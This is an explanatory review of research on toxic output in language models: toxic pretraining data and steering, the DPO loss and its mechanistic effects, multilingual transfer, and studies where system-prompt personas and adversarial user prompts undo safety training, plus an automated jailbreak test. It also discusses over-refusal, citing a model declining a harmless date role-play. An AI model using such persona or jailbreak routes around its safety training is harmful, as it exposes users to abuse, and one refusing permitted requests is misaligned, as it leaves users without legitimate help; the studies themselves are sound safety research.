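Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of them, their entanglement fell towards the others' average of about 0.8. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text might separate toxicity less clearly from other features.

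To test this on real text, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. They used the same amount of C4 for each version, about 20 billion tokens, and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. They added the posts in steps of 5 percent, up to 25 percent, and trained each version twice.

The main method they used to suppress toxicity is inference-time intervention, a form of steering. They train a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head, one of 384 small components in Olmo-1B, to separate toxic from harmless text. They choose the 30 heads where this works best and shift their activations while the model writes:

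New activation = old activation − strength × toxicity direction

The weights stay the same, so whoever runs the model can adjust the strength or turn steering off. Li and colleagues tried strengths of 4, 8 and 12. They gave the models 3,000 openings each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts and had Perspective rate the output, here on a scale from 0 to 100. They also measured prediction loss on ordinary web text, where higher is worse:

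| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

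Without steering, adding 4chan posts to the training data made the model more toxic. But with weak steering, the model trained on 4chan posts was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen as the one trained only on C4. The benefit was greatest when 4chan posts made up 10 percent of the data. At higher percentages, the steered models became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered C4 model.

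Li and colleagues also found the effect with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Afterwards the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 10 percent model 27.5. On RealToxicityPrompts the scores were 29.7 and 13.0, with almost the same prediction loss. After supervised fine-tuning on example replies, the 10 percent model had only a slight advantage on ToxiGen, scoring 37.6 against the C4 model's 39.3.

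These preference results may matter most in practice, because developers routinely use preference training on chatbots. But the training barely reduced the C4 model's toxicity, from 41.4 to 38.9, so it was a weak form of safety training. A stronger form might make both models polite and remove the gap between them.

Li and colleagues also tried both of NVIDIA's labelling methods on Olmo-1B. INST lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1. INST had originally done very well on the same kind of test as RealToxicityPrompts, so labels may work less reliably than the first results suggested.

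### How far the 4chan result goes

Li and colleagues overstate their result when they claim to give "a definitive answer" on whether developers should filter toxic data. Comparing the models at equal steering strength exaggerates the 4chan model's advantage, because the same strength damages that model more. Strong steering raises its prediction loss to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

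Comparing models with a similar loss is fairer. The 4chan model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85, and the C4 model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88. At these settings, the 4chan model still scores far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Steering may also work best on ToxiGen because the researchers trained classifiers on its statements to study how the models represent toxicity, and may have taken the steering directions from those classifiers.

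The evidence that entanglement explains the result is thin too. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the tiny artificial models. In Olmo-1B they measured how accurately the classifiers could recognise toxic text from the activations, and accuracy was only about one percentage point higher with 4chan data than without it. A few heads improved more, which could matter because steering uses only the best 30. The comparison also used the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data, although steering worked better at 10 percent.

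It is also unclear whether the toxicity itself helped. The 4chan posts also added more text and a lot of informal conversation, which is scarcer in C4 than in a forum. Adding the same amount of harmless forum posts instead would show whether the abuse was needed, but the study doesn't include this comparison. The researchers checked that general knowledge hardly changed when the models had seen equal numbers of tokens, but they don't report a similar check for toxicity.

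Li and colleagues treat C4 as almost free of toxic text, but about 2 percent of its pages are toxic by Mendu and colleagues' broad definition, even after blocklist filtering. So the experiment compares data that contains a little toxic text with data that has a lot more added from a single forum. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the remaining 2 percent, and it is no reason to stop filtering a crawl that already contains a lot of abuse.

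Li and colleagues also tested deliberate attacks, using an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of requests with the C4 model and 82 percent with the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 and 38.5 percent. The 7.5-point gap between the models could easily be chance with only 200 requests, and a model that has become much worse at writing may also be worse at complying.

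Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends mainly on who controls the finished model. A company that runs its own chatbot can keep steering always on, so it could accept a more toxic base model in return for easier control. But anyone who downloads the weights can leave steering off and get the model that scored 49.5, so this experiment does little to weaken the case for filtering the training data of models with public weights.

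### What the model reads last

Li and colleagues' experiment and the labelling work both suggest that pretraining data can affect how a model responds to later treatment. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) studied this directly in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, but they measured refusals of harmful requests, not toxic language. They took an OLMo-2-1B model partly trained on 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining separately on 500 million tokens of each of six kinds of text. These included ordinary web pages, mathematics and "safety text", which combined harmful scenarios and unsafe draft replies with criticism of those replies.

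All six versions then went through the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and afterwards they behaved almost identically. Lu and colleagues next gave them the same preference training for helpfulness. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the version that had ended on web pages and by 24.0 points in the version that had ended on safety text. When arithmetic training replaced preference training, the rate again fell more in the web-page version, by 16.9 points compared with 6.1.

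The order of the training text mattered as well as its content. When Lu and colleagues trained models on both safety text and web text, the refusal rate later fell by an average of 21 points if the safety text came last and 36 points if it came first. Text about how an AI model should behave gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the models probably weren't just copying phrases.

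This gives some support to the idea that including harmful text in pretraining can be useful, but the harmful text here came with criticism attached, unlike the raw posts from 4chan. The benefit was also smaller than it seems, because the safety-text version refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' output was. Refusal and toxicity don't necessarily change together. Li and colleagues used the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, and it reduced toxicity in their models.

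The protection also shrank as the models saw more text beforehand. With the same 500 million tokens at the end, it was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. In a separate test at 49 billion tokens, a final window 0.1 percent as long as the earlier training still had a clear effect, so the relative amount seems to matter. After 4 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent would be 4 billion tokens of safety text, eight times as much as Lu and colleagues used.

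## How models are trained to avoid toxic output by default

Filtering the pretraining data makes toxic output rarer, but all the filtered models described so far still produced some. Developers therefore train a base model further before releasing it as a chatbot, and they can also add protections outside the model.

### From example replies to filters

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Suppose a user asks for a joke about how lazy some nationality is. The example reply might decline in one sentence or offer a joke about Monday mornings instead. As in pretraining, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token of the example more probable. The training data contains no bad replies marked as bad, so abuse becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1.

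Preference training uses pairs of replies, labeled to show which is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method at the time. Developers first train a separate reward model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Without the penalty, the language model could drift into text that the reward model can't judge reliably, or settle on a few high-scoring answers.

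A system prompt can make a model more cautious without more training. A company that makes homework software might tell its chatbot to avoid swearing even when a pupil swears first. But this instruction is only part of the model's context, and other text in the conversation can outweigh it, much as an abusive opening outweighed CTRL's Wikipedia label.

Classifiers can screen the user's message before the model receives it and the model's reply before the user sees it. They don't change what the model would have written, so their effect disappears when someone runs the model without them. They also make mistakes. If 100 of every 100,000 replies from a chatbot were toxic, a classifier that caught 90 percent of the toxic replies and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones would block 90 toxic replies and 999 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would catch more toxic replies but also block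 more harmless ones.

Language models have become better at telling toxic statements from harmless ones. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) asked several chat models to classify ToxiGen statements as toxic or harmless. Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, wrongly called 46 percent of the harmless statements toxic. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 2024, did so for 1.1 percent and missed none of the toxic ones.

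A general safety classifier may be the wrong tool for detecting rudeness. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) compared Perspective with Llama Guard on English text from many models. The two classifiers' scores correlated fairly well (r = 0.78), but Perspective was better at detecting explicit abuse and hate speech, while Llama Guard detected subtler unsafe content.

### The DPO loss

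Rafailov and colleagues found a way to do preference training without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

Loss = −log σ(β × log [π(c | x) / π_ref(c | x)] − β × log [π(t | x) / π_ref(t | x)])

Here x is the prompt, c is the preferred (civil) continuation and t is the rejected (toxic) one. The model in training gives the whole of c a probability of π(c | x) after x, and the reference model, a frozen copy from before training, gives it π_ref(c | x). Each fraction measures how much more or less likely a continuation has become during training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that sets how close the model should stay to the reference.

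The formula starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of choice. It assumes that every reply has some hidden reward r, and that people prefer c to t with probability σ(r(c) − r(t)). Rafailov and colleagues combine this with a known result about reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The best possible model multiplies the reference probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

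r = β × log(π / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Both replies answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference contains only the two models' probabilities, which take the place of the reward model.

To see the loss at work, take the opening "I listened to your first song and". The civil continuation is "I liked the chorus" and the toxic one is "you should be ashamed". Say the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.002 and 0.008, so the insult is four times as likely. With β = 0.1, the loss is:

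| | Civil | Toxic | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.693 |
| One possible result | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.595 |
| Another possible result | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.595 |

Before training, both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.693. In the second row, the civil continuation has become twice as likely and the toxic one a quarter as likely. The loss is then −log σ(0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.25)) = −log σ(0.208), or about 0.595.

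The third row has the same loss even though the civil continuation has become *less* likely. DPO compares how much each continuation's probability has changed relative to the other's, and in both rows the odds of the civil one have improved eightfold. In the third row, some probability has moved to continuations outside the pair, and this pair alone doesn't show whether those are polite.

A smaller β lets the model move much further from the reference. If people prefer the civil continuation in nine comparisons out of ten, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of producing it rather than the toxic one are 9^(1/β) times the reference's. That factor is 81 when β is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1, though training normally stops long before the odds change that much.

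The loss also gives less weight to pairs that the model has already learned. The weight is σ(r(t) − r(c)), using the rewards implied by the current model. It falls from 0.5 at the start of the example to 0.448 in the second row. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

DPO lowers the probability of an insult but never makes it zero. In the second row, the toxic continuation would still come up once in 500 tries. The change at each token can also be small. If each token in a 20-token insult becomes about 7 percent less likely, the whole insult becomes a quarter as likely.

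### What changes inside the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for these changes in GPT-2 medium, a small and long-obsolete model. They concentrated on its neurons, of which each of the 24 layers has 4,096. A neuron compares the current activations, x, with a fixed pattern, k. Depending on how well they match, it adds some multiple of another fixed vector, v, to the activations. The neurons of one layer together add:

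Σᵢ mᵢ × vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Some of these added vectors make particular words more likely. To find the ones that promote toxic words, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's activations with 94 percent accuracy. They then picked the 128 vectors whose directions were closest to the classifier's toxic direction. One promotes swear words, another promotes words like "idiots" and "whining", and a third promotes sexual terms.

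"A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms: A Case Study on DPO and Toxicity" describes training GPT-2 medium with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences, stopping after about 6,000 pairs. On the 1,199 most challenging RealToxicityPrompts openings, the model's average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3.

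Training hardly changed the weights. The vectors that promote toxic words stayed almost identical, but the neurons that add them became less active. Tiny changes in earlier layers added up and moved the activations away from the patterns that trigger those neurons. Lee and colleagues describe this as bypassing the toxic neurons.

The vectors in those earlier layers had mostly shifted in the opposite direction to the activations. Lee and colleagues explain that inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations, which reverse the effect of a change in the neuron's vector. If the activation is −0.1, a change of −1 in the vector adds +0.1 to the total. Most neurons are inactive at any one time, so many such contributions can add up.

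To test whether the model could still write abuse after DPO, the researchers made seven of its toxic neurons respond more strongly. Its toxicity rose to 0.458, about the same as before DPO, and its perplexity didn't get worse.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this explanation, with Lee as one of the authors. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. Then they took each original model and gave only its 256 most toxic neurons the average activations they had after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this should have reproduced most of it. These are the average toxicity scores, this time from Detoxify:

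| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

Even in GPT-2, the toxic neurons account for only a quarter of the reduction. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small changes across all neurons. Between 52 and 58 percent of the neurons shifted the activations away from the toxic direction, and the others shifted them towards it. The helpful changes included higher activity in neurons that promote the opposite of toxic words, an effect the earlier explanation had left out.

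When the researchers copied over the changes in all the helpful neurons, toxicity fell about as much as with DPO, or more. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had left out every neuron that moved towards toxicity. Another test avoids this problem by using nothing from the DPO-trained model. They changed the activations of 55 percent of the neurons by 1 percent each, choosing the direction from the neuron's orientation. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral. Small, widespread changes are therefore enough to reduce toxicity, although DPO may not make quite the same ones.

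Lee and colleagues showed that a few neurons can bring toxicity back after DPO, and Yang and colleagues showed that quieting such neurons explains little of how DPO reduced it. These findings are compatible because a few neurons can undo a reduction that came from many changes. Both teams conclude that DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text in place.

Some of the reduction in toxicity in the newer models may reflect general damage to the models. Perplexity in Llama 3.1 rose from about 7 to 15, though the increase looks smaller in Yang and colleagues' results because they report perplexity as a logarithm. The other measure of quality, the overlap between the model's continuations and the real Wikipedia text, barely changed.

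These results show that a small model can become much less toxic without losing the ability to write abuse, but they don't show how a current chatbot avoids abuse. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, had no other safety training, and learned only from pairs about toxicity. They also continued web text, whereas a chatbot mostly answers requests. A chatbot's developers may have trained it for many goals at once and with other algorithms, which could change the model more deeply. Yang and colleagues expect to find similar patterns in such models but leave testing this to future work.

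### How often tuned models still write toxic text

Jain and colleagues tested 62 models, mostly from 2023 and early 2024, on openings from web documents. The base models had an average toxicity score of 0.281. Instruction-tuned models scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower, and models with preference training scored almost the same as those. Llama 2 13B Chat had the lowest average, 0.078, and the base model Pythia 6.9B had the highest, 0.328.

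Jain and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with DPO and three other preference-training algorithms, and found only negligible differences. They suggest that the preference data may matter more than the algorithm.

Newer models can still be quite toxic under pressure. Zhang, Jiang and Zou gave four instruction-tuned models 4,000 prompts from ToxiGen and counted a response as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. They then trained each model to avoid such responses. The table gives the share of toxic responses before and after:

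| Model | As released | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% | 13.7% |

The rates in the first column come from models continuing ToxiGen's hateful and harmless statements about minorities, not answering ordinary requests, so they don't mean that the models insult people in a third of their conversations. Perspective also tends to give harmless text about minorities too high a toxicity score. The rates depend on the prompts too. In another comparison in the same paper, the untreated Llama 3.2 model produced toxic text 26.8 percent of the time.

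The models produced toxic output even though they could recognise abuse. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified ToxiGen's statements almost perfectly but gave a toxic response to about two in five prompts. Zhang, Jiang and Zou used this ability to make their training data. Each model drew up a list of warning words from its own output. Whenever it wrote one of them, it checked whether the sentence was toxic and, if so, rewrote it. Zhang, Jiang and Zou then paired the original and rewritten sentences for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

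At most 0.02 percent of the rewritten texts were toxic, so the models could avoid abuse almost completely when told to check for it. The further training was less effective because it had to make them avoid abuse without being told to. Its data also came from the same dataset as the test, so it might work less well against other kinds of abuse. Accuracy on a general knowledge test held steady or improved, but Llama 3.1's perplexity rose from 1.85 to 4.44.

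These tests used models without a company's filters. Jain and colleagues, for instance, switched off the safety settings for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results don't show how often commercial chatbots are abusive today, and neither does ChatGPT's default score of 0.11 in the persona study, because OpenAI has since replaced that model.

A low toxicity score doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that refuses everything would score close to zero. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to role-play planning a date, the refusal would have passed a toxicity test. Jain and colleagues found a similar problem with BLOOMZ 560M, the least toxic of the multilingual models they compared. Its completions were poor and averaged only 96 characters, compared with 524 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which left less room for offensive content. Developers need to measure wrongful refusals separately, using harmless requests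 that resemble harmful ones.

### Other languages

Much safety training uses English. To see what happens elsewhere, Jain and colleagues collected 25,000 openings in each of the 17 languages that Perspective supports, mostly from real web pages. They sorted the languages by how much text and other material is available for each. These are the average toxicity scores:

| Model | High-resource languages | Medium | Low |
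|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.197 | 0.207 | 0.216 |
| Aya 101 | 0.179 | 0.203 | 0.212 |
| BLOOMZ 7B | 0.182 | 0.169 | 0.222 |

All three models were most toxic in the low-resource group, especially in Hindi and Czech. But the increase was slight for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the share of its openings with at least one toxic completion in ten hardly changed (26, 29 and 27 percent). The low-resource group also leaves out languages with very little text, because Perspective doesn't support them. Perspective's accuracy varies among the languages it does support, so the scores may not be comparable.

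Training in English can help a great deal in other languages. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, applied DPO to six base models using only the English pairs from Lee and colleagues. They tested the models on toxic openings in 17 languages, with 25 samples for each. The toxicity probabilities were:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
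| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only added weights in them, less than 2 percent of the total. All six models became less fluent, and the four largest changes in variety were decreases. In Aya-23, for example, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.66.

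Training models in English to avoid toxic output also reduces toxicity in other languages, apparently because the models use some of the same neurons for toxicity in many languages. Li, Yong and Bach found neurons that both respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. English training made these neurons less active, whatever the language of the prompt. In mGPT, the benefit was smallest for Hindi, Korean and Czech. It was generally larger for languages in which the model could match sentences well with their English translations, which suggests that the benefit depends on how much the model's internal representations of the two languages overlap.

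However, earlier studies that Li, Yong and Bach cite found that training a model in English to refuse malicious instructions transfers poorly to other languages. This may be because refusing requires the model to identify what the user wants, whereas making a continuation less toxic only requires making certain words less likely.

### Changing the output without retraining

Before preference training became common, researchers often tried to reduce toxicity while the model was generating text. The simplest method is a word filter, which sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero. In RealToxicityPrompts, this filter lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability only from 0.88 to 0.81 after toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.43 after non-toxic ones.

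PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the activations at every token, was more successful. Its toxicity probabilities were 0.49 and 0.17. However, the team generated only ten samples per prompt with PPLM, compared with 25 for the other methods, because each sample took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. If all prompts in a group were equally likely to produce toxic text, plain GPT-2 would have had toxicity probabilities of about 0.57 and 0.23 with ten samples, and higher ones if the prompts differed. PPLM probably did help, but perhaps by much less than the published comparison suggests.

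Researchers still develop methods of this kind, including the inference-time intervention used on the 4chan models. In *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025) mix the output of a small model trained on safe text into that of a larger one. Across four versions of Llama 2, the largest drop in toxicity was from 41.9 to 38.6 on a 100-point scale, and the smallest was from 46.18 to 46.17. In both examples they print, the treated model continues the prompt with the same phrase about an upcoming re-election, which makes no sense in the second example.

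Making a model less toxic can also make it worse at writing for or about minorities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues found this problem with prompts in African American English and prompts that mention minority identities, using both automatic measures and human judges. They trace it to accidental patterns in the toxicity datasets. If many of a dataset's toxic comments mention gay people, for instance, a detoxification method that relies on that dataset may steer the model away from the subject altogether.

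Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Simple methods greatly improved the automatic scores on RealToxicityPrompts, but the models became worse at handling minority dialects and text about marginalised groups. After strong detoxification, human raters also often disagreed with the classifier's high toxicity scores, as expected when little toxic text is left.

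Both studies are from 2021 and concern older methods, but the problem persists, at least in data filters. In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues found that these filters still flagged harmless sentences about minorities. Preference training might have the same side effect. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues would have noticed it, because they checked the quality of the models' writing only against Wikipedia text.

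### Who decides what the default is

The DPO loss has no term for toxicity. It makes whichever continuation is labelled "preferred" relatively more likely, so the default depends on who writes the labelling rules. This matters most for sexual text, where reasonable developers disagree. The developer of a writing tool for romance novelists could mark a consensual sex scene as better than a refusal, while the developer of a homework tutor could do the reverse, and both could still reject sexual insults.

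The earlier version of OpenAI's framework allowed erotica in appropriate contexts, so refusing to write an explicit scene for a novelist could count as an error. Under a stricter company's rules, the same refusal would be correct. Testers can therefore compare two chatbots' rates of wrongful refusal for sexual requests only if they apply the same rules to both.

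## How personas and instructions bring toxic output back

An operator can undo part of a chatbot's safety training without changing its weights by giving it a persona, a character to speak as, in the system prompt. In 2023, two groups of researchers tested how much abuse ChatGPT produces when given a persona, and reached different conclusions.

### ChatGPT in 90 roles

Deshpande and colleagues ran their tests in March 2023 on gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has since replaced. They assigned it 90 personas: 69 historical figures, 12 people known only by a name and a country, and nine bare descriptions such as "a good person" and "a bad person". They asked each persona about subjects including countries, religions, races, professions and activities such as singing. (They list 123 subjects in a table but give the number as 128 in the text.) They also had each persona continue 2,000 openings from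 RealToxicityPrompts. The model produced 504,450 outputs in total.

The table shows results for some individual personas and averages for some groups. The first two columns of figures come from the questions about subjects, and the last comes from the openings.

| Persona | Toxicity, subjects | Probability of responding | Toxicity, openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| A good person | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
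| A normal person | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| A nasty person | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Sportspeople | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The study's headline claim that a persona can make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic comes from comparing "a terrible person" with no persona (0.64/0.11 ≈ 5.8). Most personas had a much smaller effect. The ratio averages 3.6 for dictators and 1.4 for businesspeople.

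Scores also varied among personas of the same kind. Among male politicians, the Nelson Mandela persona scored 0.13 and the Richard Nixon persona 0.35. Deshpande and colleagues point out that such output could defame the people it imitates, since readers may think the person believed what the model made up.

ChatGPT was also more toxic about some groups than others. Averaged over all personas, toxicity was 0.22 for races and 0.33 for sexual orientations. Among races, it ranged from 0.10 for "African" to 0.29 for "Northern European". Among genders, it was higher for men and non-binary people than for women. When ChatGPT spoke as a dictator, it was more toxic about countries in Europe and the Americas than about those in Africa and Asia, and it was especially toxic about former colonial powers.

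Some of these differences reverse the usual pattern of online abuse, which targets women and Africans more often than men and northern Europeans. Deshpande and colleagues suspect that the human feedback OpenAI used in training covered some groups better than others.

### How much the test itself contributed

Most of these figures come from requests for something negative, so they don't show what a persona would say in an ordinary conversation. Toxicity averaged 0.28 across the personas when the researchers asked for something bad about a subject, 0.17 when they asked for anything at all, and 0.13 when they asked for something good.

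Even with the neutral request, more than 8 percent of responses scored above 0.5. Deshpande and colleagues warn that people who aren't looking for abuse could receive it. But seven of the 90 personas, or 7.8 percent, were openly hostile descriptions such as "a hateful person". If nearly all of their replies were toxic, these personas could account for almost all of the 8 percent. The risk would then mostly affect people using a chatbot that somebody had set up to be hostile.

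Taking the highest of five scores also favours a large effect, especially because the researchers describe scoring toxicity only when ChatGPT responded. With no persona, it responded 13 percent of the time, so at that rate five attempts would produce no answer for about half of the subjects (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). With the persona "a bad person", it would answer almost every time, which gives it many more chances of a high score.

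The test with openings avoids this problem, because ChatGPT continued each one only once. "A nasty person" scored 0.53, 5.9 times the default's 0.09, so the effect of an openly hostile persona isn't an artefact of taking the highest score. The effect of historical figures is less certain. The score for dictators fell from 0.40 to 0.16, and Nixon scored 0.13, almost the same as Jawaharlal Nehru at 0.12.

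The replies were scored only by Perspective, which is sensitive to swearing. A reply in the voice of Genghis Khan that promised to crush the members of a profession under his horse's hooves scored 0.43, while a foul-mouthed complaint about children in the voice of the journalist Hunter S. Thompson scored 0.92. Differences in vocabulary may therefore explain part of the difference between personas. Perspective may also have missed threats in neutral language. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that conversations written by language models can contain such threats.

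The probability of responding also needs some care, because Deshpande and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases, such as an apology at the start of a reply or the words "language model". A persona's refusal in character could therefore be counted as a response. The researchers checked 200 responses by hand and found no errors, but that is only about two for each persona.

### A second study finds a smaller effect

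Later in 2023, *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested mainly GPT-4, which was then new. The first test used 52,002 typical requests. The replies had an average toxicity score of 0.027, and only 13 scored above 0.5. Most of those 13 were replies to requests that asked for something abusive or asked about offensive words.

They then wrote 20 requests for insults aimed at nobody in particular and combined them with various roles in the system prompt. For comparison, they used ten requests chosen at random. These are the average toxicity scores:

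| Role | Random requests | Requests for insults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.104 | 0.543 |
| Five random roles | 0.068 | 0.387 |
| Five roles with very toxic replies in an existing dataset | 0.192 | 0.503 |
| Five foul-mouthed fictional characters | 0.126 | 0.581 |

With no role, changing the request from a random one to an insult raised the score by 0.44, while adding a role raised it by at most 0.09. Zhang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the content of the prompt matters more than the role, and that roles have a smaller effect than the earlier study found.

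This conclusion depends on which requests and roles the researchers chose. In Deshpande and colleagues' data the order is reversed, with toxicity varying by up to 0.58 across personas but by at most 0.19 (from 0.13 to 0.32) across wordings of the request. Zhang, Shen and colleagues compared very different requests but tried only five roles of each kind, none as blunt as "a terrible person".

The models' default refusal rates also differed. GPT-3.5 had refused 87 percent of the time in the earlier study, while GPT-4 answered all 20 requests for insults without any role, so a role had no refusals to overcome. GPT-4 did refuse to insult identifiable groups, such as gay people. The two studies' results could have conflicted on whether a role would overcome those refusals, but the table covers only untargeted insults.

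Zhang, Shen and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was up to twice as toxic in German and Portuguese as in other languages. The scoring method probably explains most of this difference. On the requests for insults, German replies scored 0.602 and English replies 0.406. After both sets went through translation into English, the German replies scored 0.395 and the English replies 0.387. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) cites separate research showing that the usual method rates German text as more toxic.

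### Prompts from real users

Researchers wrote the requests in both of these studies. To study how models reply to real users' prompts, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, searched the first exchange in each of more than a million conversations between users and 25 language models, taken from a public collection. A classifier, HateBERT, rated 6,571 of the first replies, less than 0.7 percent, as probably hateful.

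They then put the prompts behind those replies to five open models and kept the ones that led to the highest Perspective scores. The result, Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), has 2,546 prompts, some of which users had written to defeat a model's safeguards. For comparison, Luong and colleagues made a set of ToxiGen prompts that were about as toxic in themselves. These are average toxicity scores on a scale from 0 to 100:

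| Model | TET | ToxiGen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
| Orca 2 7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.9 | 18.5 |

Scores on TET are high partly because the researchers selected prompts that had already produced toxic replies. They used Llama 2, Orca 2 and Zephyr in the selection, but not ChatGPT, whose score was still more than four times as high on TET. So a prompt's toxicity is a poor predictor of the reply's toxicity. Zhang, Shen and colleagues had found the same in ordinary requests, where the correlation between the two was only 0.34.

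TET is weak evidence of how often users encounter abuse, since its prompts are about one in 400 of the original conversations and among the worst. It does show that real people write instructions that elicit toxic output far more effectively than a hateful statement does. All the models compared are now obsolete.

### Newer models

The largest later study of personas is *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026). They translated most of the 2023 personas into Chinese and assigned them to four models: DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 Turbo and Tencent's Hunyuan-Standard. Under each persona, each model answered six kinds of request about each of 240 social groups, three times each, for a total of more than 1.4 million texts.

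Liu and colleagues measured the effect of a persona in two ways. They divided the toxicity with a persona by the default toxicity for the same group and the same kind of request, and they used regression to estimate the average increase for each category of persona:

| Model | Typical or high ratio for a hostile persona | Average increase for a strongly affected category |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Above 10 | Nearly 0.40 |
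| Ernie 4.5 Turbo | Above 40 | 0.21 to 0.22 |
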